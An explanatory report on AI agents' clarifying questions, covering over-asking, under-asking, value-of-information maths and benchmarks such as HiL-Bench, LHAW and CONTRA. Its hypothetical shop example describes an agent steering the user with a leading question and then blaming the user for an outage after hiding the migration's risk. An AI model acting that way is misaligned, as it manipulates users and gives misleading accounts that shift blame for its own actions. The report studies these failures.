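# How AI agents' clarifying questions go wrong: over-asking, leading questions and shifted responsibility

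## What a clarifying question is for, and three ways it fails

A clarifying question is one that an AI agent asks its user, before or during a task, to find out what the user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent that misreads a request can therefore book the wrong ticket or rewrite the wrong file, as well as give a poor answer. A question at the right moment can prevent such mistakes.

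Asking can also go wrong. An agent can ask for something it could have found out itself, word a question so that the user settles for an easier task, or use the user's answer to blame them for a bad outcome. Researchers have measured the first failure and trained models to avoid it. There is much less evidence on the other two, and most of it comes from theory and from studies of how people respond to questions.

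### Why requests leave things out

People often leave details out of requests. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London that omits the budget, the preferred departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. People can omit details even when they have them to hand. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier study in which hired annotators had to pass on a complete instruction through a chat window, but gave all of it only 34% of the time.

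Other gaps exist because the facts were never recorded. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, study planning jobs such as delivery routes and staff schedules, where a rule may exist only in people's heads or an accident may have changed the situation that morning. If a dispatcher asks for today's routes and forgets to mention that one driver must be back by 10:00, the agent can't find that out by rereading the request.

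A missing detail is not by itself a reason to ask, because an agent can fill many gaps on its own. For coding work, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates details about how the program should behave from details about which files need changing. An agent can find the files by searching the code.

### Guess, look or ask

An unsure agent can guess, look for the answer, or ask. Guessing means picking the most likely reading and getting on with the job. Looking means checking the request, the conversation, the files or whatever else its tools can reach.

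The standard way to choose among them comes from decision theory, where the "value of information" is the improvement in a decision that a new piece of information can be expected to bring. Asking pays when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost to the user. Dong and colleagues write the value of a question q as

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after y) − V(b)

Here b is the agent's current belief about what the user wants, and V(b) is the expected result of the best action under that belief. The sum runs over the possible answers y, each weighted by its probability p(y). The agent asks only if VoI(q) is larger than c, the time and effort the question requires of the user.

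To see how the rule works, suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent, "Add a button that exports the orders to a spreadsheet." The orders page has a filter, so the button could export every order or only the orders the filter currently shows. Say the first reading is 70% likely and the second 30%. Building the wrong one means 60 minutes of rework. Answering a question takes the owner 5 minutes. Looking through the project's notes takes 1 minute and settles the matter 90% of the time.

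| Move | Working | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier reading | 0.30 × 60 | 18 minutes |
| Ask at once | 5 | 5 minutes |
| Look first, then ask if the notes do not settle it | 1 + 0.10 × 5 | 1.5 minutes |

Asking the question takes 5 minutes and avoids an expected loss of 18 minutes, so it is much better than guessing but much worse than a one-minute look-up. An agent that compares asking only with guessing will find many questions justified, which is one way over-asking starts.

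The ranking depends on the numbers. Asking beats guessing if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/60, or about 8%. Looking first beats asking at once if the look-up succeeds more than one time in five. If rework took 10 minutes instead of 60, guessing would lose 3 minutes on average and would beat an immediate question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that last case, in which the user could easily correct the assistant after it had acted. The paper's method estimates the value of asking and of acting, then picks the higher. By its estimates, a question often added nothing.

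The minutes in the table also lump together costs that fall on different parties. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, charge separately for delay, for each search, for interrupting the person and for the person's time in answering. They also let the agent learn from failed searches. If the answer is in the records with probability p, and one search finds it there with probability α, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

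q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, and after two failures the chance that the next one succeeds is about 14%. The agent should eventually give up and ask, and how soon depends heavily on the penalty for an interruption. In the paper's numerical example, each period of delay carries a penalty of 1. The agent should ask at once if the penalty for an interruption is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

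The value of a clarifying question depends on how its answer would change the decision, not on how much uncertainty it removes. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a candy-blending task in which two ingredient prices in the records are out of date. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so asking about it cannot improve the plan. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so the agent should ask about maltose and not about glucose syrup.

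### One export button, three bad questions

The first failure is over-asking, which means asking questions whose answers aren't worth the user's effort. These are especially self-answerable questions, which the agent could have answered from the request, the conversation, the files or its tools. Suppose the shop owner's request links to a ticket specifying that exports follow the filter. The agent asks, "Should the export cover all orders, or only the filtered ones?" and the owner replies, "It's in the ticket." The agent has applied the decision rule with the wrong value for the user's effort. If it counts the owner's 5 minutes as zero but the look-up as a minute, it will ask every time.

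Now suppose the ticket does not mention the filter, and a filtered export would take the agent much more work. The agent asks, "A full export is simple and reliable, and filtering would add complexity. Shall I go with the simple version?" The owner, who wanted the filter, says, "Sure, fine." This is a leading question, one whose wording, options or choice of topic pushes the user towards a particular answer. The agent could have got the same result by asking about column order and never mentioning the filter.

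Under the rule, a question has value because people who want different things will answer it differently, but a leading question gets many of them to give the same answer. Suppose the wording leads 80% of the owners who want a filtered export to accept the full one. The agent then still builds the wrong export in 0.30 × 0.80, or 24%, of cases, which wastes an average of 14.4 minutes. Adding the 5 minutes for the question gives 19.4, which is worse than the 18 minutes for guessing without asking. Asking takes longer than guessing once the wording sways more than about 72% of these owners. The agent also proceeds as if the matter were settled, a harm to the owner that the arithmetic leaves out.

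How often agents do this is unclear, but they often have the opportunity. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons its coding agent, Claude Code, stops work, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to give the user a choice between proposed approaches. Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%. When Claude Code offers a choice of approaches, it also decides which ones to include and how to describe them. These figures are not evidence of steering, which Anthropic did not test for.

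In the third exchange, the export needs a change to the shop's database. The agent asks, "This requires a database migration. Proceed?" It does not mention that the migration will lock the orders table, and the owner has no way of knowing. The owner says yes, the checkout goes down for an hour, and the agent writes in its summary: "The outage resulted from the migration you approved." This is shifted responsibility, in which the user is blamed for an answer they lacked the information, time or choice to decide well. If the agent had explained the lock and offered to run the migration overnight, and the owner had still chosen to go ahead right away, that would have been a real decision, and the owner could fairly be held partly responsible for the outage.

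This failure changes who bears the loss. In the model of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the user and the assistant share a single reward, so an hour lost to the user counts in full when the assistant chooses what to do. If approval removes that loss from the agent's reward, a bad action carries little penalty for the agent once someone has said yes, even though the user still loses the hour. About 11% of Claude Code's stops in the Anthropic sample were to get approval or confirmation, and these are the places to look for this failure, though an approval request can be proper.

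Some of these failures are harder to detect than others. An evaluator can catch over-asking by reading the ticket. To catch a leading question, the evaluator needs to know how the owner would have answered a neutral one. Shifted responsibility is harder still, because the evaluator has to establish what the owner knew and could have refused. These differences probably explain a good part of why the research is uneven.

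### The opposite error

Under-asking means guessing when only the user could have supplied the answer. In the shop, the agent under-asks if it finds no mention of the filter in the ticket and builds the full export without checking. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, point out that such silent assumptions take more work to correct as time passes, because later code builds on them.

Telling an agent to ask more can make it miss fewer necessary questions but ask more needless ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents a mixture of complete and shortened task descriptions and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. Under the neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask on 81% of the shortened tasks and never asked needlessly. Stronger encouragement cut that failure rate to about 10%, but the model then asked needlessly on 24% to 36% of the complete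 tasks. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since Sonnet 3.5's successor, Claude Sonnet 4, improved on both counts under the strongest encouragement. Both models are old now, but the experiment shows why the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of its performance, since the count doesn't separate necessary questions from needless ones.

Remedies for one failure can also worsen another in less obvious ways. A fixed penalty on every question discourages over-asking but encourages guessing. Short questions with ready-made options save the user time, but they also give the agent more control over what the answer can be. Requiring approval before every risky step guards against silent guesses, but it also creates a record of approvals that the agent can later cite to shift responsibility to the user.

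### Rewards and simulated users

Most attempts to train models to ask better questions use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, which may differ from what the designer intended. One reward component in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 point if the model makes the right choice among answering, clarifying and declining to answer, and −0.5 otherwise. That can teach a model when to ask but not what to ask, since a neutral question and a loaded one earn the same point. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering tasks, checks each question separately for whether the context had already answered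 it and whether the person who filed the bug report could answer it.

Training needs more conversations than people can reasonably supply, so a second language model usually plays the user. This simulated user answers the agent's questions from a hidden goal, which is the full task description that the agent does not see. In the experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the simulated user had the complete bug report and answered only from it. If the report did not contain the answer, the simulated user said it did not have the information.

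Training with simulated users is convenient, but it makes the task somewhat too easy for agents. Tang and colleagues compared an ordinary simulated user with 19 human participants on the same planning tasks. When the agent had submitted a wrong plan, the simulated user left out the fact that would have corrected it in 7% of replies, and the people left it out in 43%. An agent trained with the simulated user will therefore learn to treat guessing as safer than it is, because the correction nearly always arrives. Answering a question also doesn't take 5 minutes out of a simulated user's day, so training accounts for that lost time only if the designer includes it in the reward. The simulated user also has a complete goal in its prompt, so its view on the filter is settled from the start, while the shop owner who said "Sure, fine" may not have had a settled view.

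## HiL-Bench: scoring agents on which questions they ask

HiL-Bench tests whether AI agents ask for facts that only a person could give them. Scale AI, which produces training data and evaluations for AI models, published it in April 2026. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe its 300 tasks and the results for four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks when given all the facts, and 1% to 39% when they had to ask for some of the facts.

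Most coding benchmarks can't reveal this weakness because they give the agent a complete description of the task. When a description leaves something out, an agent that guesses correctly scores the same as one that asks.

### How the team planted the gaps

Half of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real software repairs. The other half come from BIRD, in which the agent turns a plain-English question into an SQL database query. The team chose tasks that the best models could already solve about 85% of the time, so that a failure would probably come from poor asking rather than a lack of skill. Human annotators then removed some of the facts in each task or made them unclear, and called each gap a blocker. There are 1,131 blockers, three to five per task.

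Missing information makes up 42% of them, such as a request for the number of "quick pit stops" with no definition of how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools in which the schools listed are in southern California.

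An agent must not be able to look up or guess a blocker's answer. Annotators rejected any gap with a conventional answer, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer would fill it in without asking. The team also tested each task on models and kept it only if those that couldn't ask questions failed at least 95% of the time and at least one model nearly always succeeded when given all the answers.

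In the export-button example, the best move was to spend a minute looking through the notes. In HiL-Bench, the agent can never find the answer by looking, but it usually has to look around before it can notice that something is missing. On the database tasks, the share of blockers Claude Opus 4.6 resolved fell from 61% to 11% when the team gave it only the written request and no access to the database.

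The agent asks its questions through a tool called ask_human. The tool simulates a user with a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question". According to Scale AI's leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, agents are told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve themselves. An agent that asks nothing therefore had permission to ask.

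### Question precision, blocker recall and Ask-F1

Question precision is the share of an agent's questions that target a blocker. Blocker recall is the share of the blockers that the agent resolved by asking. An agent can get high precision by asking one safe question, or high recall by asking about everything, so the benchmark combines the two in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

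Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers. Four of the questions hit different blockers, so recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is therefore 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%. If the agent had asked only the four useful questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 89%.

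The formula has a simpler form when every hit resolves a different blocker. With h hits, n questions and k blockers, it becomes

Ask-F1 = 2h / (n + k)

In the example, that is 8/55, again 14.5%. This version makes it easier to see when one more question would raise the expected score. If the question has probability p of hitting a new blocker, the expected score becomes 2(h + p) / (n + k + 1), which is higher than before if p is greater than h / (n + k), or half the agent's current score. An agent with an Ask-F1 of 40% gains from any question with more than a 20% chance of a hit, while an agent at 80% needs more than a 40% chance.

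### Agents mostly ask too little

The table below gives the results of Trinh and colleagues. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask | Questions per task | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
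| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 1.5 | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 2.7 | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
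| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 4.7 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

When agents can ask questions, the best pass rates are 38% on database tasks and 12% on software tasks according to the paper's text, but 39.3% and 9.4% in its results table. The longer leaderboard in the paper's newest version matches the table.

GPT-5.4 mainly asked too few questions. A database task has about four blockers, and GPT-5.4 asked an average of 1.7 questions per task, so even if every question had resolved a blocker, it would have resolved only about 43% of them. It often failed to notice that information was missing. In one attempt at a task to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge.

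Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many questions on the database tasks, but nearly two-thirds of them failed to identify a missing fact. Trinh and colleagues describe these questions as broad or poorly targeted. The ask_human tool rejects a question that names the general topic but not the missing fact, so asking how to handle pit stops would probably fail, while asking for the time limit would succeed.

Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about as often in both domains, but its precision fell from 54.3% on database tasks to 26.3% on software tasks. About 3.5 of its 4.7 questions per software task were off target, and it left about 2.3 of the 3.6 blockers unresolved. By this measure, it was over-asking and under-asking on the same tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models rely on common engineering habits in software work and so fill gaps with confident guesses. That could explain the low recall, but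 not why so many of Claude's questions were off target.

In the blog post *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) also suggest that Claude fails because it notices a problem and does nothing about it. They report that Claude recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", meaning attempts in which it pursued the wrong goal or invented information. The evidence is thin, because the 45% is 9 out of 20 attempts, all on database tasks and all without the ask_human tool. When Claude had the tool, the count was 8 out of 20.

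The newest version of the paper also has scores for later models:

| Model | Tasks | Solved when it had to ask | Blocker recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Database | 27% | 52% | 69% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 32% | 55% | 43% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Database | 39% | 63% | 43% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Software | 15% | 35% | 27% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Database | 29% | 43% | 65% | 52% |
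| Kimi K2.6 | Software | 0% | 14% | 55% | 22% |

GPT-5.5's recall is about twice as high as GPT-5.4's in both domains, and its precision is also higher on database tasks. The order at the top of the leaderboard means little, because Scale AI gives Claude Opus 4.7 an overall pass rate of 27.7%, plus or minus 5.3 points, a range that includes Claude Opus 4.6's 24.3% and GPT-5.5's 29%. These scores describe the agents of spring 2026, and AI companies have released newer models since.

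The best recall in either table was 63%, so even that agent left more than a third of the blockers unresolved. Under-asking hurts an agent's results more than a wasted question does, because the agent can't solve a task correctly until it has resolved every blocker.

The first results all come from one harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. A follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), tested commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with their own built-in tools for asking. By default they asked very little, partly because some of them discourage or block questions once the agent has started writing code. Codex, running GPT-5.5, averaged 0.5 questions and solved 7% of tasks. When the researchers gave it a separate question tool and told it that it must ask or it would fail, it averaged 4.7 questions and solved 53%. Claude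 Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, rose from 3% to only 12% with a similar push, and to 15% in the best set-up the researchers found. So the agents ask few questions at least partly because of their default settings, and an instruction to ask helped Codex much more than Claude Code.

Agents are also slow to turn to a person when a fault blocks their work. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents faults they could not fix. In 98.6% of runs without a tool for handing the problem to a person, the agents collected enough evidence to recognise the fault, after an average of about 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls. Adding a hand-over tool reduced these extra calls, although some models largely ignored it, and encouraging its use risked making agents hand over faults they could have fixed. These agents needed to report a fault, not ask what the user wanted, so the result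 supports the HiL-Bench finding only indirectly.

### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is an awkward reward for this because a single score at the end of an attempt doesn't show which questions helped. They replaced it with two simpler rewards. The agent gets 0.3 for each question about an unresolved blocker and loses 0.1 for each question that isn't about any blocker or repeats one about a blocker already resolved. At the end, it also gets the share of blockers it found, so finding two out of four adds 0.5.

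The per-question part sets a break-even point. If a question has a probability p of hitting a blocker, its expected reward is

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1

This is positive when p is above 0.25, so on these terms alone, the agent gains from asking any question with more than a 25% chance of a hit.

The coverage part lowers that threshold. In a task with four blockers, a new hit also adds 0.25 to the final reward, for a total of 0.55. The break-even probability is then 0.1/0.65, or about 15%, so an agent that misses five times for every hit still gains slightly. Heavy spamming still loses reward overall. The agent with 50 questions and four hits would earn 1.2 for the hits and 0.8 for coverage but lose 4.6 for the misses, for a total of −2.6.

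A fixed threshold of 15% is reasonable for a weak agent but too low for a strong one. If an agent has an Ask-F1 of 80%, questions with a 20% chance of a hit raise its reward but lower its Ask-F1. An agent whose questions almost never hit does best by asking nothing, which earns a reward of exactly zero. The researchers tried to prevent this by giving the coverage reward only if the agent finds at least one blocker. But an agent that finds none has zero coverage anyway, so the condition changes nothing.

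HiL-Bench's reward also doesn't depend on how much an answer is worth to the user. In the export example, asking was better than guessing when the chance of a wrong guess was above 8%. If a wrong guess caused 10 minutes of rework instead of 60, that threshold would rise to 50%, but the reward would be the same. It deducts the same 0.1 for a quick yes-or-no question as for one that requires the user to search old emails, whereas PPP, a training method, grades questions by the effort they cause.

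The team trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 other tasks from each domain. The scores appear in the charts in Scale's copy of the paper, *HiL Bench*. On database tasks, training raised Ask-F1 from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks solved from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%, a gain of only about two tasks out of 30. The improvement in asking is more convincing. On database tasks, the trained model, which is fairly small, scored higher than GPT-5.4's 32.1%, though GPT-5.4 was tested on the full set.

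Each copy also improved in the domain it had not trained on. In the charts, the copy trained on software appears to reach an Ask-F1 of 30% on database tasks, and the copy trained on databases appears to reach 12% on software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues consider this transfer the most important finding. They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, not just habits that suit one kind of task.

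That may be right, but a model could also improve in both domains by learning that something is always missing and that specific questions get answers. Both domains use the same ask_human tool, the same strict judge and three to five blockers in every task. Running the trained model on tasks with no blockers would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned to detect uncertainty should ask almost nothing there.

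### What a missed question can mean

Claude Opus 4.6's precision of 26.3% may understate how many of its questions are useful, because the ask_human tool rejects every question that isn't about a registered blocker, including sensible ones. Suppose the export button were a HiL-Bench task with blockers for the filter and the date format. If the agent asked whether to include cancelled orders, the shop owner might be glad of the question, but the tool would reply "irrelevant question" and the training reward would deduct 0.1. Human auditors reviewed each task five or six times, which should have caught most other gaps that would make a solution wrong. But users also have preferences that no test checks, and an agent trained on this reward learns not to ask about them.

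Mistakes by the judge explain much less. Trinh and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human annotators and found that it accepted 91% of the relevant questions, and that 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise Claude's precision on software tasks from 26.3% to only about 28%. But the annotators also judged questions by their relevance to the registered blockers, so this check doesn't cover good questions about other matters.

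A question the agent could answer itself, such as one about the filter when the ticket already covers it, gets the same reply as the question about cancelled orders. Low precision therefore can't show how much of an agent's asking is over-asking. The benchmark's designers could fix this by also putting some answers in an old ticket or a configuration file, registering them as findable, and counting questions about them separately. The reward in *Asking What Matters* already makes this distinction.

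HiL-Bench never puts a blocker's answer in the files, so it can also reward an agent for giving up looking there. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh and colleagues first let agents skip a question if they could work out the answer from the codebase, then replaced that instruction with a rule that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". Claude Code's pass rate rose by 22%, apparently a relative increase from a low starting point. The rule suits HiL-Bench, where an answer inferred from the code is bound to be a guess. In the shop, an agent following the same rule would ask about the filter even with the ticket open.

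The benchmark wouldn't detect the damage, because all 300 of its tasks have something missing, whereas Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested agents on complete tasks. A high Ask-F1 is good evidence that an agent can find real gaps when a task has them, but weak evidence that it will not ask questions when nothing is missing.

Wording doesn't affect the score either, as long as the question is specific enough. "Filtering would add complexity, so shall I export everything?" should count as a hit on the filter blocker, and the tool would return the stored answer, "only the filtered orders". A neutral question would earn the same 0.3. The leading question does no harm in the benchmark because the stored answer can't change, but the shop owner might well have said, "Sure, fine." An agent that already tends to ask leading questions can therefore go through this training without being penalized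 for them.

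## Looking before asking: the rule and its limits

An agent should look for an answer before asking for it if looking takes little effort and has a fair chance of working. HiL-Bench can't test this rule, because the agent can never find the missing facts by looking. Other researchers have built tests that can, and their results support the rule but also show agents searching long after they should have asked.

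### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which the company describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026), treats clarifying questions as a protection against pursuing the wrong goal. One of its examples shows an error of under-asking, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The Model Spec says the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, "and ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

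An agent can also state its assumption. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the spec, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline. OpenAI says users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so a company that builds a product on the model can make it ask more or less. OpenAI also wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda", which rules out leading questions, among other things.

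Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any rule Anthropic might have written. Under this approach, Claude has to judge for itself whether the answer to a clarifying question is worth the interruption.

Wording this general suits a document that has to cover every kind of conversation. But an agent can't use it to work out how many failed searches justify a question, and an evaluator couldn't use it to mark a particular question right or wrong.

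More specific instructions do change how much agents ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with missing details and varied what they told it about the user's time. In the strictest version, the user was very busy, and the agent was supposed to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The gain in the table is the increase in the average share of a task's checkpoints completed, compared with agents that couldn't ask.

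| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer, do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The value of additional questions fell quickly. With the strictest instruction, each question added about 0.13 points. Going from 186 questions to 266 added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per extra question. The extra questions might still be worthwhile for a user who is there waiting, but probably not for anyone else. The experiment used one model and a simulated user, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

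### Flagging questions the agent could have answered

LHAW also has a method for detecting self-answerable questions. Pu and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed pieces of information to make 285 incomplete versions. A language model rated each piece for criticality (whether the task fails if the agent gets it wrong) and guessability (whether the agent could recover it). Both ratings are 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combine into a priority score:

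priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of the output file has a guessability of 0 because someone has to tell the agent what it is. The name of an input file gets 0.5 because the agent could find it by listing the folder's contents. If both names are essential to the task, the output file's name has a priority of 1 and the input file's name has a priority of 0.5. A universal default has a guessability of 1, so its priority is 0.

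The team then checked these ratings by running agents on each incomplete task without letting them ask questions. They classed the missing information as critical if every run failed, and as benign if every run reached the same successful result, since the agents could evidently infer it. This check matters because a language model may misjudge what an agent could find out.

When agents could ask questions, another language model judged each one against 21 flags in seven groups. The first three flags below make up the over-clarification group.

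| Flag | When the judge raises it |
|---|---|
| Redundant questions | The agent repeats a question or asks for information it has already received |
| Unnecessary questions | The agent asks about something the task description already states |
| Excessive cost | The agent asks at least three questions and the gain is too small for their number (a cost-efficiency below 0.3) |
| Inferable information asked | The agent asks for something it could have discovered by exploring |

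The flag for inferable information belongs to a different group, question targeting. If the shop owner's request had specified a filtered export, the agent's question about the filter would count as over-clarification, but if the specification were in a file the agent hadn't opened, the same question would fall under question targeting. Both are over-asking as this report uses the term, and the look-first rule is meant to prevent the second.

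The judge's results for each group, as a share of the runs in which the agent asked something, were as follows:

| Model | Over-clarification | Over-clarification when the task failed | Under-clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 46% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 26% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 30% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 16% | 31% |

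GPT-5.2's high rate is consistent with its low gain per question. On MCP-Atlas, one of the three benchmarks, being able to ask questions raised the share of tasks solved by 32 points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.2 gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with Sonnet's 0.17, so it needed more than twice as many questions for the same improvement.

These models are several generations old, and Pu and colleagues told the agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and that they should ask for any missing details. An agent without that prompt would probably trigger the over-clarification flags less often.

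The link between over-clarification and failure is also partly built in, because the excessive-cost flag depends on how much the questions improved the result. An agent that asks three sensible questions and then fails for another reason can trigger it. This would make the flag a poor training signal, since whether a question was sensible depends only on the information the agent had when it asked, not on whether it later made a mistake in the code.

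### CONTRA: testing a question before asking it

An agent could instead check its questions before the user sees them. CONTRA, the method of Fang and colleagues, does this for coding tasks and needs no extra training. It works in six steps:

1. **Propose questions.** A language model reads the written requirement and lists possible questions. In each round it writes some with the existing list in view and some without, then merges duplicates. It stops after two rounds with nothing new or when it reaches a set limit.
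2. **Write two answers to each.** The model turns each question into two versions of the requirement that differ only in how they answer it.
3. **Drop irrelevant questions.** A question must concern what the program is required to do.
4. **Drop questions the requirement already answers.** The model must cite text that supports one answer and rules out the other. If it can't, the question stays.
5. **Build both versions.** The model writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts if at least two of the three programs agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
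6. **Ask, then reconsider.** After each reply, the model picks another question that still needs an answer or stops. The experiments allowed at most five questions.

Suppose CONTRA tests the question about the export button using a shop with 40 orders and a filter that shows 12 of them. Programs that export every order produce 40 rows and programs that export only the filtered orders produce 12, so CONTRA keeps the question. It would drop a question about whether to write the export as one function or two, because the spreadsheet would be the same either way.

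The vote among three programs is meant to stop bugs from looking like real differences. If each program independently had a 10% chance of a bug, at least two would have bugs only 2.8% of the time, and they would also need to produce the same wrong output to win the vote. Programs written by the same model probably share more mistakes than independent programs would, so the vote gives less protection than this calculation implies.

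Step 5 is a rough version of the value-of-information rule. It tests whether an answer would change the program, but not how much the user would care, so a change in date format counts as much as a missing set of orders. The only allowance for the user's time is the limit of five questions.

Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with three other methods on ClarifyCodeBench, using 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. Direct prompting lets the model ask questions or write code. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews the proposed action and requests clarification if necessary. ClarifyGPT writes several programs from the same requirement and turns the differences between them into questions. The scores below are averages over four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. F1 combines precision and recall, as HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 does.

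| Method | Question precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with every model, from 35.4% with GPT-5-mini to 50.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. ClarifyGPT's precision is low partly because programs can disagree when one of them has a bug, even if the requirement is clear. Precision here also counts questions on the complete tasks, where no question is needed, so high precision is better evidence here than in HiL-Bench that an agent isn't asking needless questions.

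The check in step 4 prevents many self-answerable questions. Without it, precision with GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2% to 26.5%. Recall also fell slightly, from 34.6% to 32.4%, probably because the agent used some of its five questions on things it had already been told.

Better questions made little difference to the finished code. CONTRA found about twice as many of the important gaps as direct prompting, but the share of correct programs rose only from 56.1% to 57.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 62.5% to 64.6% with GPT-5.5. For most of the extra gaps, the agent must either have been able to guess the right answer or have failed the task for some other reason, so even a question whose answer would change the program may not be worth the user's time.

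CONTRA also requires a lot of computation, since each question that reaches step 5 needs six programs. A lighter version checks a question only when the agent is about to ask it, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. Three of the models lost little F1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 dropped from 50.5% to 35.7%.

The bigger limitation for an agent with tools is that step 4 checks only the written requirement. If the shop owner's ticket is in another system, CONTRA finds nothing in the request about the filter, confirms that the answer changes the export, and approves the question. To prevent that, the check would also have to search the files and records the agent can reach, which is much more work than rereading a paragraph.

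### Going ahead on a stated assumption

Fang and colleagues also built a version of CONTRA for Claude Code that works after the agent has finished and doesn't interrupt the user with questions. It lists the choices the agent made, what the request left open, and what the agent could have done differently.

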